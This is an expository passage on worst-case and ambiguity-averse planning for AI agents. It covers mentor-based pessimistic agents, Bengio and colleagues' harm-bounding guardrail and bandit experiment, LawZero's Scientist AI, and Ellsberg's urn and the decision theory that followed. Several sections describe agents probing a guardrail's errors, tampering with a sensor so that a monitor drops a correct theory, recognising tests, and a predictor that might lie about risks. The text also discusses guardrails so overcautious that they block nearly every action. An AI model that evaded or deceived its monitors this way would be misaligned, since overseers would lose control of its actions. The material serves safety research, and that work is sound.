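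Mentors also take control at random times and keep it for many steps, which keeps the agent from undoing a pilot's turn. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. They also prove a safety result like the one from 2020, with a bound that doesn't depend on how complex the true world is.

The agent needs a lot of the mentors' time. In the proof's schedule, a mentor takes over at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and stays for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about 4% after a trillion. This would be impractical with human mentors but perhaps not with a fallback program.

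### Regret and a cap on caution

Another remedy is to judge policies by regret, the difference between the best value possible under a model and the value the policy gets under that model. The agent then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. With all four treatment models, the largest regret is 0.4 for the new drug, 0.8 for the usual drug and 0.6 for no drug, so the agent gives the new drug instead of nothing.

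Using regret also removes the influence of models in which every option is equally disastrous, because every option has zero regret there. But it treats a missed gain as being as bad as an equal loss. Suppose one model predicts that an untried action would be perfect, with a value of 1, and another predicts that it would be fatal, with a value of 0. The agent will try the action if its current policy is worth less than 0.5. That might be reasonable for a dying patient with no other options, but not for the operator of a nuclear reactor. The proof of the safety theorem also no longer works when the agent uses regret.

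A cap on caution makes the agent ignore sufficiently unlikely possibilities. In Heger's version, the agent disregards the worst returns if their combined probability is below a chosen level. Cohen and Hutter's β is already such a cap, because the agent ignores models outside the most probable share, and at 0.95 the patient does get the usual drug. But the cap depends only on how probable a model is, not on how bad the outcomes it predicts are, so the agent ignores a 4% chance of a contaminated batch whether the contamination causes a rash or kills the patient. Lowering β also weakens the safety theorem directly.

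The cap doesn't have to be the same everywhere. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues propose adjusting caution to the uncertainty of the network that estimates danger, because existing methods for safe exploration often produce overly conservative policies. A limit on the probability of harm under each plausible model would take severity into account, but it requires someone to define harm, and Cohen and Hutter designed their agent for cases where nobody can.

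## Bounding the probability of harm over plausible hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies worst-case reasoning only to the probability of harm, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent applies it to everything the agent values. The paper leaves the agent's way of choosing actions unchanged and adds a guardrail, a separate check that estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit.

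Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that testing a system before release can't replace checking each action. Tests cover only some cases, so passing them doesn't show that the system is safe. Conditions may differ in real use, and a capable system may recognize that it is being tested.

The guardrail uses a list of theories, each of which is a world model that also gives the probability of harm for each action in each situation. As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, Bayes' rule updates the theories' prior probabilities, and the proofs assume that one of the theories is true. The aim is to compute an upper bound on the true theory's probability of harm. Designers still have to specify what counts as harm, and the guardrail does not protect against harms they leave out.

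### A committee with one correct member

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. Suppose that nine of ten members see no risk in an action and the tenth sees a 50% risk. The average is 5%, so the action passes a guardrail with a 10% limit. If the tenth member is right, the true risk is 50%, ten times the average. The highest estimate is at least as high as the true risk, whichever member is right.

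Theories are not equally credible, and taking the highest estimated probability of harm over a long list of them would block nearly every action, much as pessimism can stop Cohen and Hutter's agent from acting. The guardrail therefore needs a rule for excluding implausible theories. Bengio and colleagues prove two bounds, each with its own rule.

### When observations are independent

The first bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability $w$ by the probability of harm $h$ that it predicts, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's $h$ as its estimate. Write $w^*$ and $h^*$ for the true theory and $\tilde w$ and $\tilde h$ for the chosen one. Once the true theory is the most probable on the list,

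$$w^*\,\tilde h\ \ge\ \tilde w\,\tilde h\ \ge\ w^*\,h^*$$

The first step holds because $w^*$ is at least $\tilde w$, and the second because the chosen theory has the largest product. Dividing by $w^*$ shows that the estimate $\tilde h$ is at least the true risk $h^*$.

With enough independent data, the true theory becomes and remains the most probable. But nobody can tell when this has happened, and until then the estimate can be too low. Suppose the true theory has a probability of 0.1 and predicts a 50% risk, while a rival has a probability of 0.9 and predicts a 10% risk. Multiplying each theory's probability by its predicted risk gives 0.05 and 0.09, so the guardrail selects the rival and reports a 10% risk.

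If the true theory is not among those considered, the estimate may never become reliable. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% under the first theory and 40% under the second. Getting 55 heads in 100 tosses is ordinary luck, but it makes the first theory 58 times as probable as the second. Later runs of luck reverse this, and the posterior swings back and forth forever. If tails means harm, the guardrail's estimate of the risk is 40% whenever the first theory is much more probable, although the true risk is 50%.

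### When observations depend on past actions

An agent's observations are usually not independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next. The second bound does not assume independence. Like Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem, it relies on the fact that the posterior probability of the true theory rarely falls far below its prior.

To see why, let $W$ be 1 divided by the true theory's current probability. Suppose two theories are equally probable, so $W$ is 2. The true theory gives rain a 50% chance and the other gives it 90%. If it rains, the true theory's probability falls to 0.36 and $W$ rises to 2.8. If it stays dry, the probability rises to 0.83 and $W$ falls to 1.2. Each outcome has a 50% chance under the true theory, so the average of $W$ is still 2.

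The same cancellation happens with any list of theories. Let $w_j$ be the current probability of theory $j$ and $P_j(z)$ the chance it gives to the next observation $z$. Then the average of the next $W$ is

$$\sum_{z} P^*(z)\,\frac{\sum_j w_j P_j(z)}{w^*P^*(z)}\ =\ \frac{1}{w^*}\sum_{z}\sum_j w_j P_j(z)\ \le\ \frac{1}{w^*}$$

where $P^*$ is the true theory's prediction and $z$ runs over the observations that the true theory considers possible. The predictions can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions.

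Bengio and colleagues compare $W$ to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that price, and make money on average. So the chance is at most 5%. More generally, there is at least a $1-\delta$ chance that the true theory's probability always stays above $\delta$ times its prior.

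The guardrail therefore ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and the theories ranked above it. This keeps every theory with a probability of at least α. If α is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, the true theory has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of staying in the set at every step. While it is in the set, the highest risk predicted by any theory in the set is at least the true risk. The failure rate $\delta$ is for the whole life of the system, not for each action separately.

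The condition requires a very small α. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the true theory has a prior of 0.00098. To limit the probability of failure to 5%, α must be below 0.05 × 0.00098, or about 0.00005. The guardrail can then drop a theory only when its probability is less than about 1/20,000 of the total probability of the theories ranked at or above it. At α = 0.1, the bound on the probability of failure is 0.1 / 0.00098, or about 102. Any α above 0.00098 gives a bound greater than 1, which guarantees nothing.

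Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't require ranking the theories. The bound is the largest product of a theory's posterior and its predicted harm, divided by $\delta$ times the true theory's prior. In this example, the division multiplies that product by 20,480, so the bound usually exceeds 100% and is useless.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. Each of the ten arms had a random subset of ten possible features. A hidden list specified which features counted, and an arm's average reward was the number of those features it had. Rewards also included random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists corresponds to a theory.

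If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, which works out to about 4.1. Bengio and colleagues made high rewards dangerous to mimic a conflict between profit and safety. The agent favored the arms it expected to give the highest rewards. Episodes also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail blocked every arm. The experiment covered 10,000 episodes.

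All four guardrails blocked arms whose estimated risk exceeded a limit, C. One used the true theory, which would be unknown in practice. Another averaged the risk over all theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The other two each used one of the bounds. The table summarizes the results, with three rows for the second bound because its results depended heavily on α.

| Guardrail's estimate of risk | Explosions | Reward |
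|---|---|---|
| True theory | Almost none at low C, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Average over theories | None at low C, many at higher C | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Second bound, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocked almost every arm |
| Second bound, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to averaging, sometimes lower and sometimes higher |
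| Second bound, α near 1 | Many | Higher up to a point, then lower at C = 0.1 as early explosions cut episodes short |
| First bound | Few | Low |

Even the guardrail that used the true hypothesis allowed many explosions at C = 0.1, because the limit applies to each step separately. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

The extreme caution at low α follows from the game's rules. At the first step the guardrail keeps all 1,024 theories, and under the worst of them every feature adds reward. The next table gives the risk of a single pull at this step for a threshold of 4.1.

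| Features the arm has | Average risk over theories | Risk under the worst theory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 13% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 45% |
| 5 | 14% | 81% |

With a 10% limit on the probability of harm, averaging over the hypotheses allows arms with up to four features, but taking the worst case allows only arms with two or fewer. In about 57% of episodes, none of the ten arms has two or fewer features, so the game ends before the first pull. With averaging, the game ends this way in about 1% of episodes.

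Evidence removes the worst theories slowly. If a theory's forecast for an arm is off by 1, each pull of that arm typically makes the theory about 1.65 times less probable relative to the truth. Reducing its relative probability by a factor of 20,000 takes about 20 pulls, which is most of an episode.

When α is high, the guardrail keeps too few theories. At α = 0.1, it initially keeps only ten of the 1,024 equally probable theories, and how it breaks ties determines which ten. At α = 1, it keeps only the most probable theory and is no better than a planner with a single model.

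Bengio and colleagues also checked the estimates directly, using an agent that chose arms at random, with no guardrail or explosions to interrupt it. At large α, the second bound was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theory guarantees, but the estimates were usually too low for arms with a true risk of 50%. The good overall result came from less dangerous arms, where an underestimate matters less.

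The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the worst case to the average, but its setup was favorable to averaging. The computer drew the hidden lists from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. The average was therefore exactly calibrated, so about 5% of the pulls with an average risk of 5% would cause an explosion. In real applications the prior is a guess, and the worst case is meant to protect against a bad guess. Bengio and colleagues did not report a test with a wrong prior.

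### Harm and recorded harm

More data cannot always separate a correct theory of harm from an incorrect one. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and learns about leaks from a sensor. Theory A says that harm occurs when the plant leaks, and theory B says that it occurs when the sensor records a leak. As long as the sensor works, the two theories predict the same data, so every observation changes their probabilities by the same factor. If B starts out nine times as probable as A, it stays nine times as probable.

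Suppose an action unplugs the sensor and raises the pressure, and theory A predicts a 60% risk of harm from it while theory B predicts none. The weighted average is 6%, so a guardrail that averages would allow the action at a 10% limit. A guardrail that uses the highest risk among the theories it keeps would block the action if α is at most 0.1, because it would then keep A. Here the worst case is clearly better than the average, whether or not the prior is accurate.

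The protection has to work the first time. Suppose the agent unplugs the sensor and the plant leaks. Under A, readings from other instruments make the leak 99% certain. The sensor records nothing, which B predicted and which was very unlikely under A. The odds of A fall from 1 in 9 to about 1 in 900, and the guardrail may soon drop A. An accidental sensor failure would have the same effect.

Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest that the true theory should treat tampering with the record as harmful in itself. For a small enough α, the set very probably contains both theories while the record is intact, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

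### Estimating the posterior

The bandit's 1,024 theories are few enough for a computer to check one by one. With 50 yes-or-no unknowns instead of ten, there would be about $10^{15}$. Bengio and colleagues suggest amortized inference, in which a neural network is trained to estimate posterior probabilities directly so that the guardrail can get them quickly. Bengio argues that more computing power, even without more data, would bring these estimates closer to the true posterior.

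Finding the worst plausible theory is harder than estimating an average. A sample of 400 theories from the posterior estimates the average risk with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, however many theories there are. A theory with a probability of 0.00005 appears about once in 20,000 samples, yet it may be the worst plausible one. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the network to search for cautious theories but leave this problem open. They also suggest using partial theories, comparable to the stories people tell about what could go wrong, because a complete theory of the world would be too large to compute with.

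LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, is developing these ideas under the name Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. The guardrail can also reject questions whose premise is almost certainly false, since probabilities conditional on such a premise are unreliable. When the stakes are high, a second copy can check the first, although copies trained the same way would probably share many mistakes.

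*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design. A network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it should learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it. A second network, the Explainer, proposes a few statements that bear on a question. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages its answer over several such sets. These short explanations play the role of the partial theories suggested in 2024.

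The paper assumes that the Predictor's estimates approach the true posterior with enough computation. It lists requirements for sorting the training data but does not give a finished method. In November 2026, LawZero's research page still described the guardrail as something it expected Scientist AI to provide.

### From the worst theory to the average

The 2026 guardrail compares the Predictor's probability of harm if the system releases an answer with its probability of harm if the system withholds it, rather than searching for the worst plausible theory. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% risk that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction".

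The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Raising a risk from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 0.01% to 0.02%. The guardrail is therefore sensitive to small absolute risks when the risk of withholding an answer is even smaller.

Both probabilities are averages over theories, so a single theory that predicts harm may have little effect on them. Suppose withholding an answer carries a 0.1% risk, and a theory with a probability of 0.005% predicts certain harm from releasing it. If the other theories predict no extra risk, the average rises to only 0.105% and the log-odds by about 0.05. The 2024 guardrail with an α below 0.00005 would have kept this theory and blocked the answer. Averaging avoids most of the overcaution seen in the bandit experiment, but it gives up the bound on the true risk.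 Bengio and colleagues state that their 2026 guarantees are relative to the posterior, and that whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards is a separate question.

Small increases can also add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases accumulated, the odds would rise 148-fold, and a risk of 0.01% would become about 1.5%. The paper assumes a limit on the total increase, which developers must check for each application. It also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which is not true when an aircraft is running out of fuel.

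### Agents that search for the guardrail's mistakes

An agent can exploit a guardrail's learned estimate of harm as it can any other learned model. Suppose the estimator wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions. If its errors are independent, an agent that keeps proposing different dangerous actions has a 63% chance of getting one through within 1,000 attempts. An agent that learns which kinds of dangerous actions pass would need fewer attempts. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed this kind of exploitation as an open problem.

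The 2026 paper addresses the related danger that the Predictor itself might develop goals and lie about risks to achieve them. Training rewards the Predictor only for fitting the data, never for the consequences of its answers. The paper proves that the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar losses, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase such a share. Nobody can currently compute either number.

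To show why the first number might be tiny, the paper considers a chatbot that could cause severe harm only if the guardrail misjudged 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each misjudgment had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but this calculation does, and real errors are unlikely to be independent because a single mistaken belief about which advice is harmless could cause thousands of the misjudgments.

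The theorem does not cover adversarial questions. The paper proves that if the Predictor converges as assumed, questions on which it is wrongly confident become rare among those it receives in use. But an agent looking for loopholes seeks out those questions. The paper proposes estimating the Predictor's error separately and making the guardrail stricter where that error is large, and leaves this to future work.

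A more capable guardrail would be harder to fool. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. One answer is that people already use commercial models, and LawZero hopes to attach its guardrail to them, as The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports.

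An agent can also misuse a forecast without trying to deceive the guardrail. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a language-model agent that was handling an appeal to restore a video and planned to file a dispute. A predictive guardrail of a different design returned a risk score of 0. The agent took this as confirmation that all the procedural conditions were met and filed the dispute.

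## Ellsberg's urn: whether it is rational to plan for the worst model

Bengio's 2024 guardrail evaluates an action by the worst plausible theory, while the 2026 version uses an average over theories. Economists and philosophers have long debated the more general question of whether a rational person may give the worst probabilities extra weight. Much of the debate goes back to an imaginary urn in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

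The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person bets on the color of one ball drawn at random, for a prize of $100. They choose between the first two bets in the table, and then between the last two.

| Bet | Pays 100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | red | 1/3 |
| Black | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
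| Black or yellow | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer betting on red to betting on black, and prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". His evidence came from asking people informally about imaginary bets, not from a controlled experiment.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely than black. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow. Yellow's probability cancels out, so black must be more likely than red. The contradiction does not depend on how much the person values money, because each bet pays either 100 or nothing.

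The choices conflict with Leonard Savage's theory. Savage had shown that anyone who obeys a few rules of consistent choice acts as if they maximize average utility under a single probability distribution. Under one of these rules, the sure-thing principle, a payoff that two options share should not affect the choice between them. If the ball is yellow, the bets on red and black both pay nothing, and the bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both pay 100, so someone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

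When Ellsberg pointed out the conflict, some people changed their choices, but a number of thoughtful people kept theirs. Savage was one of them, at least when Ellsberg last asked him.

Ellsberg's explanation was that people respond to ambiguity, his term for how little they know about the odds. The chance of red is known, while the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. To explain the choices, the person has to consider the worst probabilities for each bet rather than the worst outcome, because every bet can pay nothing.

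### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which became a journal article in 1989, turned this idea into a theory. It gives each option $f$ the rating

$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\ \mathbb{E}^{P}\bigl[u(f)\bigr]$$

where $u$ is the utility of an outcome and $C$ is a credal set. This is the maximin rule with $C$ as the ambiguity set. For the urn, take $C$ to be every distribution in which red has a probability of 1/3, and measure utility in dollars. The bet on red is then worth 33 and the bet on black 0. "Red or yellow" is worth 33 and "black or yellow" 67. The rule makes both of the common choices.

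The theory weakens a standard axiom called independence, which says that a person who prefers $f$ to $g$ should also prefer a coin flip between $f$ and $h$ to a coin flip between $g$ and $h$, whatever $h$ is. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when $h$ is equally good whichever ball comes up, and they call the weaker axiom certainty-independence.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the axiom because mixing two ambiguous options can cancel their ambiguity. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 in the worst case. A ticket that becomes one of these bets on the flip of a fair coin wins with probability 1/3 whatever the proportion of black to yellow, so it is worth 33 before the coin lands. Full independence would forbid rating the ticket above the bets it combines. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good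 as either one.

Their other axioms are conventional. The person can rank all options without cycles, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good whichever ball comes up is at least as good overall. According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms exactly when the formula reproduces those preferences for some utility scale and some credal set. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, only one credal set works.

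The theorem derives the set of distributions from the person's choices and does not determine which set the evidence supports. The axioms allow a set with one distribution as well as the set of all distributions.

The size of the set matters even in the urn. A person who plans for the worst case over the full range for black would rather bet on red than on black even if the urn held only one red ball and the 60 others. Ellsberg found that many people would still choose the color with known odds after one ball of that color was removed, but that they would switch at some point. His rule therefore takes a weighted average of an option's value under the best estimate and its value under the worst distribution. With a quarter of the weight on the best estimate (equal numbers of black and yellow), the bet on black is worth about 8. As red balls are removed, the person switches to black when only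 seven are left.

Ellsberg's rule is equivalent to applying the maximin rule to a smaller set, in which the chance of black lies between 1/12 and 7/12. If a sample from the urn raised the weight on the best estimate to three quarters, the bet on black would be worth 25, and the preference for red would be much weaker.

### A plan that the person later abandons

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use examples to argue that Ellsberg's choices stop looking sensible once they become part of a sequence. Their paper, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, is an early version of *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009).

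A person holds a ticket that pays 100 if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow. Someone draws the ball and announces only whether it is yellow. If it is not, the person chooses whether the ticket will pay on red or on black.

Before the announcement, planning to choose black amounts to holding "black or yellow", worth 67, while planning to choose red amounts to holding "red or yellow", worth 33. The person therefore plans to choose black.

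Suppose the person learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. If the urn contains $b$ black balls, the chance of red is now $30/(30+b)$, which lies between 1/3 and 1. In the worst case, choosing red is worth 33 and choosing black is worth 0, so the person chooses red.

Someone who does not foresee this change can lose money for certain. Suppose they can have a "red or yellow" ticket for free or pay $1 for the flexible ticket. They pay because they plan to choose black, but then they choose red. They end up with the free ticket's payoff minus $1, whichever ball is drawn.

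Someone who does foresee it would pay up to 33 dollars to avoid the announcement, even though the information is free. Without the announcement, they would choose black and hold a ticket worth 67 dollars. If they heard it, they would end up with a ticket worth 33.

A person could also stick to the plan no matter what. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this makes choices depend on money already spent. Suppose the ticket pays on yellow only if the person buys that feature in advance, at a price of up to 33 dollars. Someone who buys it plans to choose black, and someone who declines because the price is too high plans to choose red. Once both learn that the ball is not yellow, they have the same information and options, but sticking to their plans makes them choose differently.

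Hanany and Klibanoff have proposed an update rule that keeps the original plan by discarding the distributions that would lead the person to abandon it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that the set of distributions then depends on what the person wanted to do, when only the facts should change it.

### Information that makes every answer less certain

When the person hears that the ball is not yellow, the probability of red widens from exactly 1/3 to a range between 1/3 and 1. If they had heard that it was yellow, the probability of red would have been 0. Dilation is the more extreme case, in which the range widens whatever the person learns.

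Someone draws a ball from only the 60 black and yellow ones, whose proportion is completely unknown, and flips a fair coin. A ticket pays 100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The chance of winning is 1/2 whatever the proportion, so the ticket is worth 50.

The ticket becomes a bet on black if the coin lands heads and a bet on yellow if it lands tails. The chance of either color could be anything from 0 to 1, so the ticket's worst-case value falls to 0 after the flip. A person who follows the maximin rule at each step would buy the ticket for $49 before the flip and sell it for $1 afterward, losing $48 for certain.

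The wider range is not itself a mistake, because the coin reveals which unknown the ticket depends on, and nobody knows the proportion of black balls. The loss comes from rating the ticket by the bottom of the range when nothing suggests that the bottom is more likely than the top.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. He adapts the diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets offered at different times that exposes an inconsistency. Applied to the urn, one bet loses 10 dollars if the ball is black and wins 15 if it is yellow, and the other does the reverse. Each bet could lose 10 dollars, so a worst-case planner who judges them separately rejects both, even though accepting both guarantees a gain of 5 dollars.

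The example is less damaging than the coin ticket because a person who knows that both offers are coming will accept both under the maximin rule. After accepting the first bet, they have no reason to refuse the second, which raises the worst case from −10 to 5. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, similarly reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people without exact probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

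### Paying for commitment

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, defends ambiguity aversion by making the trade-off explicit. In Savage's theory, a person's choices depend only on what can still happen (consequentialism), and the person later wants to carry out the plan they made (dynamic consistency). Siniscalchi points out that these two properties cannot both hold if every attitude to ambiguity is allowed, because together they are equivalent to Savage's updating rule and the sure-thing principle.

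He prefers to keep consequentialism and use consistent planning, in which a person chooses the best plan among those they will actually follow. He agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that it is irrational not to foresee one's own changes of mind. But he denies that avoiding the announcement shows a dislike of information. The person avoids it as a way to commit to a plan, and someone who could commit without avoiding it would never be worse off for learning more.

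His modified example shows the two effects separately. Without an announcement, the person must choose between "red or yellow", worth 33, and a plain bet on black, worth 0. With the announcement, they can choose again after hearing whether the ball is yellow. The plan "black if it is not yellow, otherwise yellow" is worth 67, so the announcement is worth 33 to a person who can commit to that plan. A person who cannot commit will switch to red after hearing that the ball is not yellow. That leaves them with "red or yellow", worth 33, so they gain nothing from the announcement.

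This explains the behavior, but the person who cannot commit still loses 33 dollars by their own reckoning. Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that an ambiguity-averse person could change how they think about the odds, unlike a smoker who throws away cigarettes to resist a craving. Siniscalchi answers that the person may have considered that and still prefer red after the announcement.

The disagreement matters less for a program, because its designers can make it carry out the policy it chose at the start. It would then choose black after the announcement and win two times in three on average, whatever the urn contains. A program that recalculated its worst case at every step would behave like the person who does not foresee changes of mind. Cohen and Hutter's agent recalculates in this way, so in principle it could pay for an option and then abandon the plan that justified paying.

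### Rectangular sets of distributions

Epstein and Schneider avoid the conflict by restricting the set. As Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain, a set $C$ is rectangular for an announcement if, for any two members $P$ and $Q$, it also contains

$$R(\omega)=P(E)\,Q(\omega\mid E)$$

where $\omega$ is the color of the ball and $E$ is whichever announcement goes with that color. The new distribution takes the chances of the announcements from $P$ and the chances after each announcement from $Q$.

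Ellsberg's set fails this test when the announcement is whether the ball is yellow. Let $P$ be the urn with no black balls, where the chance of "not yellow" is 1/3. Let $Q$ be the urn with no yellow balls, where the chance of red given "not yellow" is also 1/3. Multiplying these two probabilities gives a 1/9 chance of red, which means 10 red balls in an urn known to contain 30. The set would pass if the announcement were only whether the ball is red.

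The smallest rectangular set that contains the original set allows any chance of red from 1/9 to 1. The table shows the downside of using it.

| Bet | Worst case, original set | Worst case, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 33 | 11 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 33 | 33 |
| Black or yellow | 67 | 0 |

The person now plans to choose red and still wants to after the announcement. But the enlarged set includes an urn with only red balls, so they rate a bet that wins two times in three as worthless. They have gained consistency by ignoring a fact they know. The alternative is to apply the theory only to announcements that cause no conflict, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this leaves ordinary situations without an answer.

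Rectangularity, the condition that makes robust Markov decision processes solvable, has the same structure. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary can combine any allowed probabilities at one step with any allowed probabilities at the next, just as $R$ combines $P$ and $Q$. The planner can therefore calculate backward one step at a time and will not want to abandon its policy later. The drawback is the same as for the courier crossing the bay, whose worst case combined a bad wind on the way out with an opposite bad wind on the way back.

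### Other rules on the same decision

*Decision theory under uncertainty* (Etner, Jeleva and Tallon, 2009) surveys the many other rules that economists have proposed. The invented example below compares four of them with the maximin rule. A delivery robot can take a paved road, a gravel track, a shortcut across a field, or a ford through a river. The robot has three equally probable models: soft ground with high water (A), firm ground with high water (B), and firm ground with low water (C).

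| Route | A | B | C | Average | Worst | Half worst, half best | Largest regret | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Track | 25 | 64 | 64 | 51 | 25 | 44.5 | 36 | 49 |
| Field | 0 | 81 | 81 | 54 | 0 | 40.5 | 40 | 36 |
| Ford | 9 | 9 | 100 | 39.3 | 9 | 54.5 | 72 | 28.4 |

A planner that maximizes expected utility chooses the field, which has the highest average. A maximin planner chooses the road. A planner that weights the best and worst cases equally chooses the ford, even though it is nearly worthless under two of the three models, because this rule ignores any outcome between the extremes.

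Minimax regret chooses the track, whose largest regret is 36. If the road closes, the best value under model A falls from 40 to 25, so the field's largest regret falls to 25 while the track's stays at 36. The rule then switches to the field, even though it had not chosen the road.

Smooth ambiguity aversion passes a plan's value under each model through a curve that makes low values count for more, then averages the results. The last column uses the square root as the curve and squares the average to return to the original scale. The track also scores highest under this rule. A more sharply bending curve would bring the rule closer to maximin.

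The maximin rule, regret and the half-and-half mix do not use the models' probabilities. If new evidence lowered the probability of soft ground to 1%, the field's average would rise to about 80 and its smooth rating to about 79. The maximin rule would still choose the road, worth 40, as long as model A stayed in the set.

Expected utility cannot produce the common choices in Ellsberg's urn, and neither can minimax regret, because the regrets in the two pairs of bets are identical. A mix of the best and worst distributions produces them if the worst gets more than half the weight. The smooth rule does too, but a person who follows it can still change their mind. Suppose the urn is equally likely to contain no black balls or 60. With the square root curve, "black or yellow" is worth 67 and "red or yellow" 62 before the announcement that the ball is not yellow. Afterward, red is worth 47 and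 black 37.

However, the person would now pay only about 4.50 to avoid the announcement, compared with 33 under the maximin rule. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* argues that many of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objections do not apply to several of the newer models. The calculation supports the more modest point that the conflict costs less when aversion is milder.

### A taste for known odds or a correction for search

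Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory treats caution as a preference, like a liking for safe investments, so two people with the same evidence can use different sets of probabilities without either being wrong. A planner with a learned model has another reason for caution, the optimizer's curse, which matters even to a designer who doesn't mind unknown odds and only wants good average results.

The two reasons justify different amounts of caution. A dislike of unknown odds applies just as much to a single option as to one chosen from a thousand. The optimizer's curse arises only when the planner chooses among several options, so a penalty meant to correct it should increase with the number of options searched and the intensity of the search.

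By this standard, Ellsberg's urn gives little reason for caution. The person compares only a few bets, and comparing them doesn't make the estimated chance of 1/3 for black more likely to be too high than too low. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people bring a habit from situations in which someone else can influence the odds, such as buying a used car. If the person filling the urn could hear the bet first and then leave out the black balls, it would be right to rate the chance of black at 0.

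A planner's search can have a similar effect without any opponent, which is a reason to lower the estimated values of the actions it selects. This does not justify using the lowest conceivable estimate, because the search finds errors already in the model, whereas an opponent could create the worst possible ones.

In another reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Nehring proposes that rational choice under ambiguity should aim to be robust rather than to avoid ambiguity. This goal is closer to what a planner needs, because a robust policy can use an action with unknown odds if the policy works acceptably under every plausible model.

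Ellsberg anticipated the complaint that planning for the worst counts bad possibilities twice, because the best estimate already includes them. Whether this complaint applies to a planner depends on how the estimate was made. An ordinary learned model's estimate does not correct for the planner's tendency to select overrated actions, so lowering it counts nothing twice. Smith and Winkler's method already corrects for this by pulling each estimate toward a prior, so lowering the result again would count the error twice if the prior is right.

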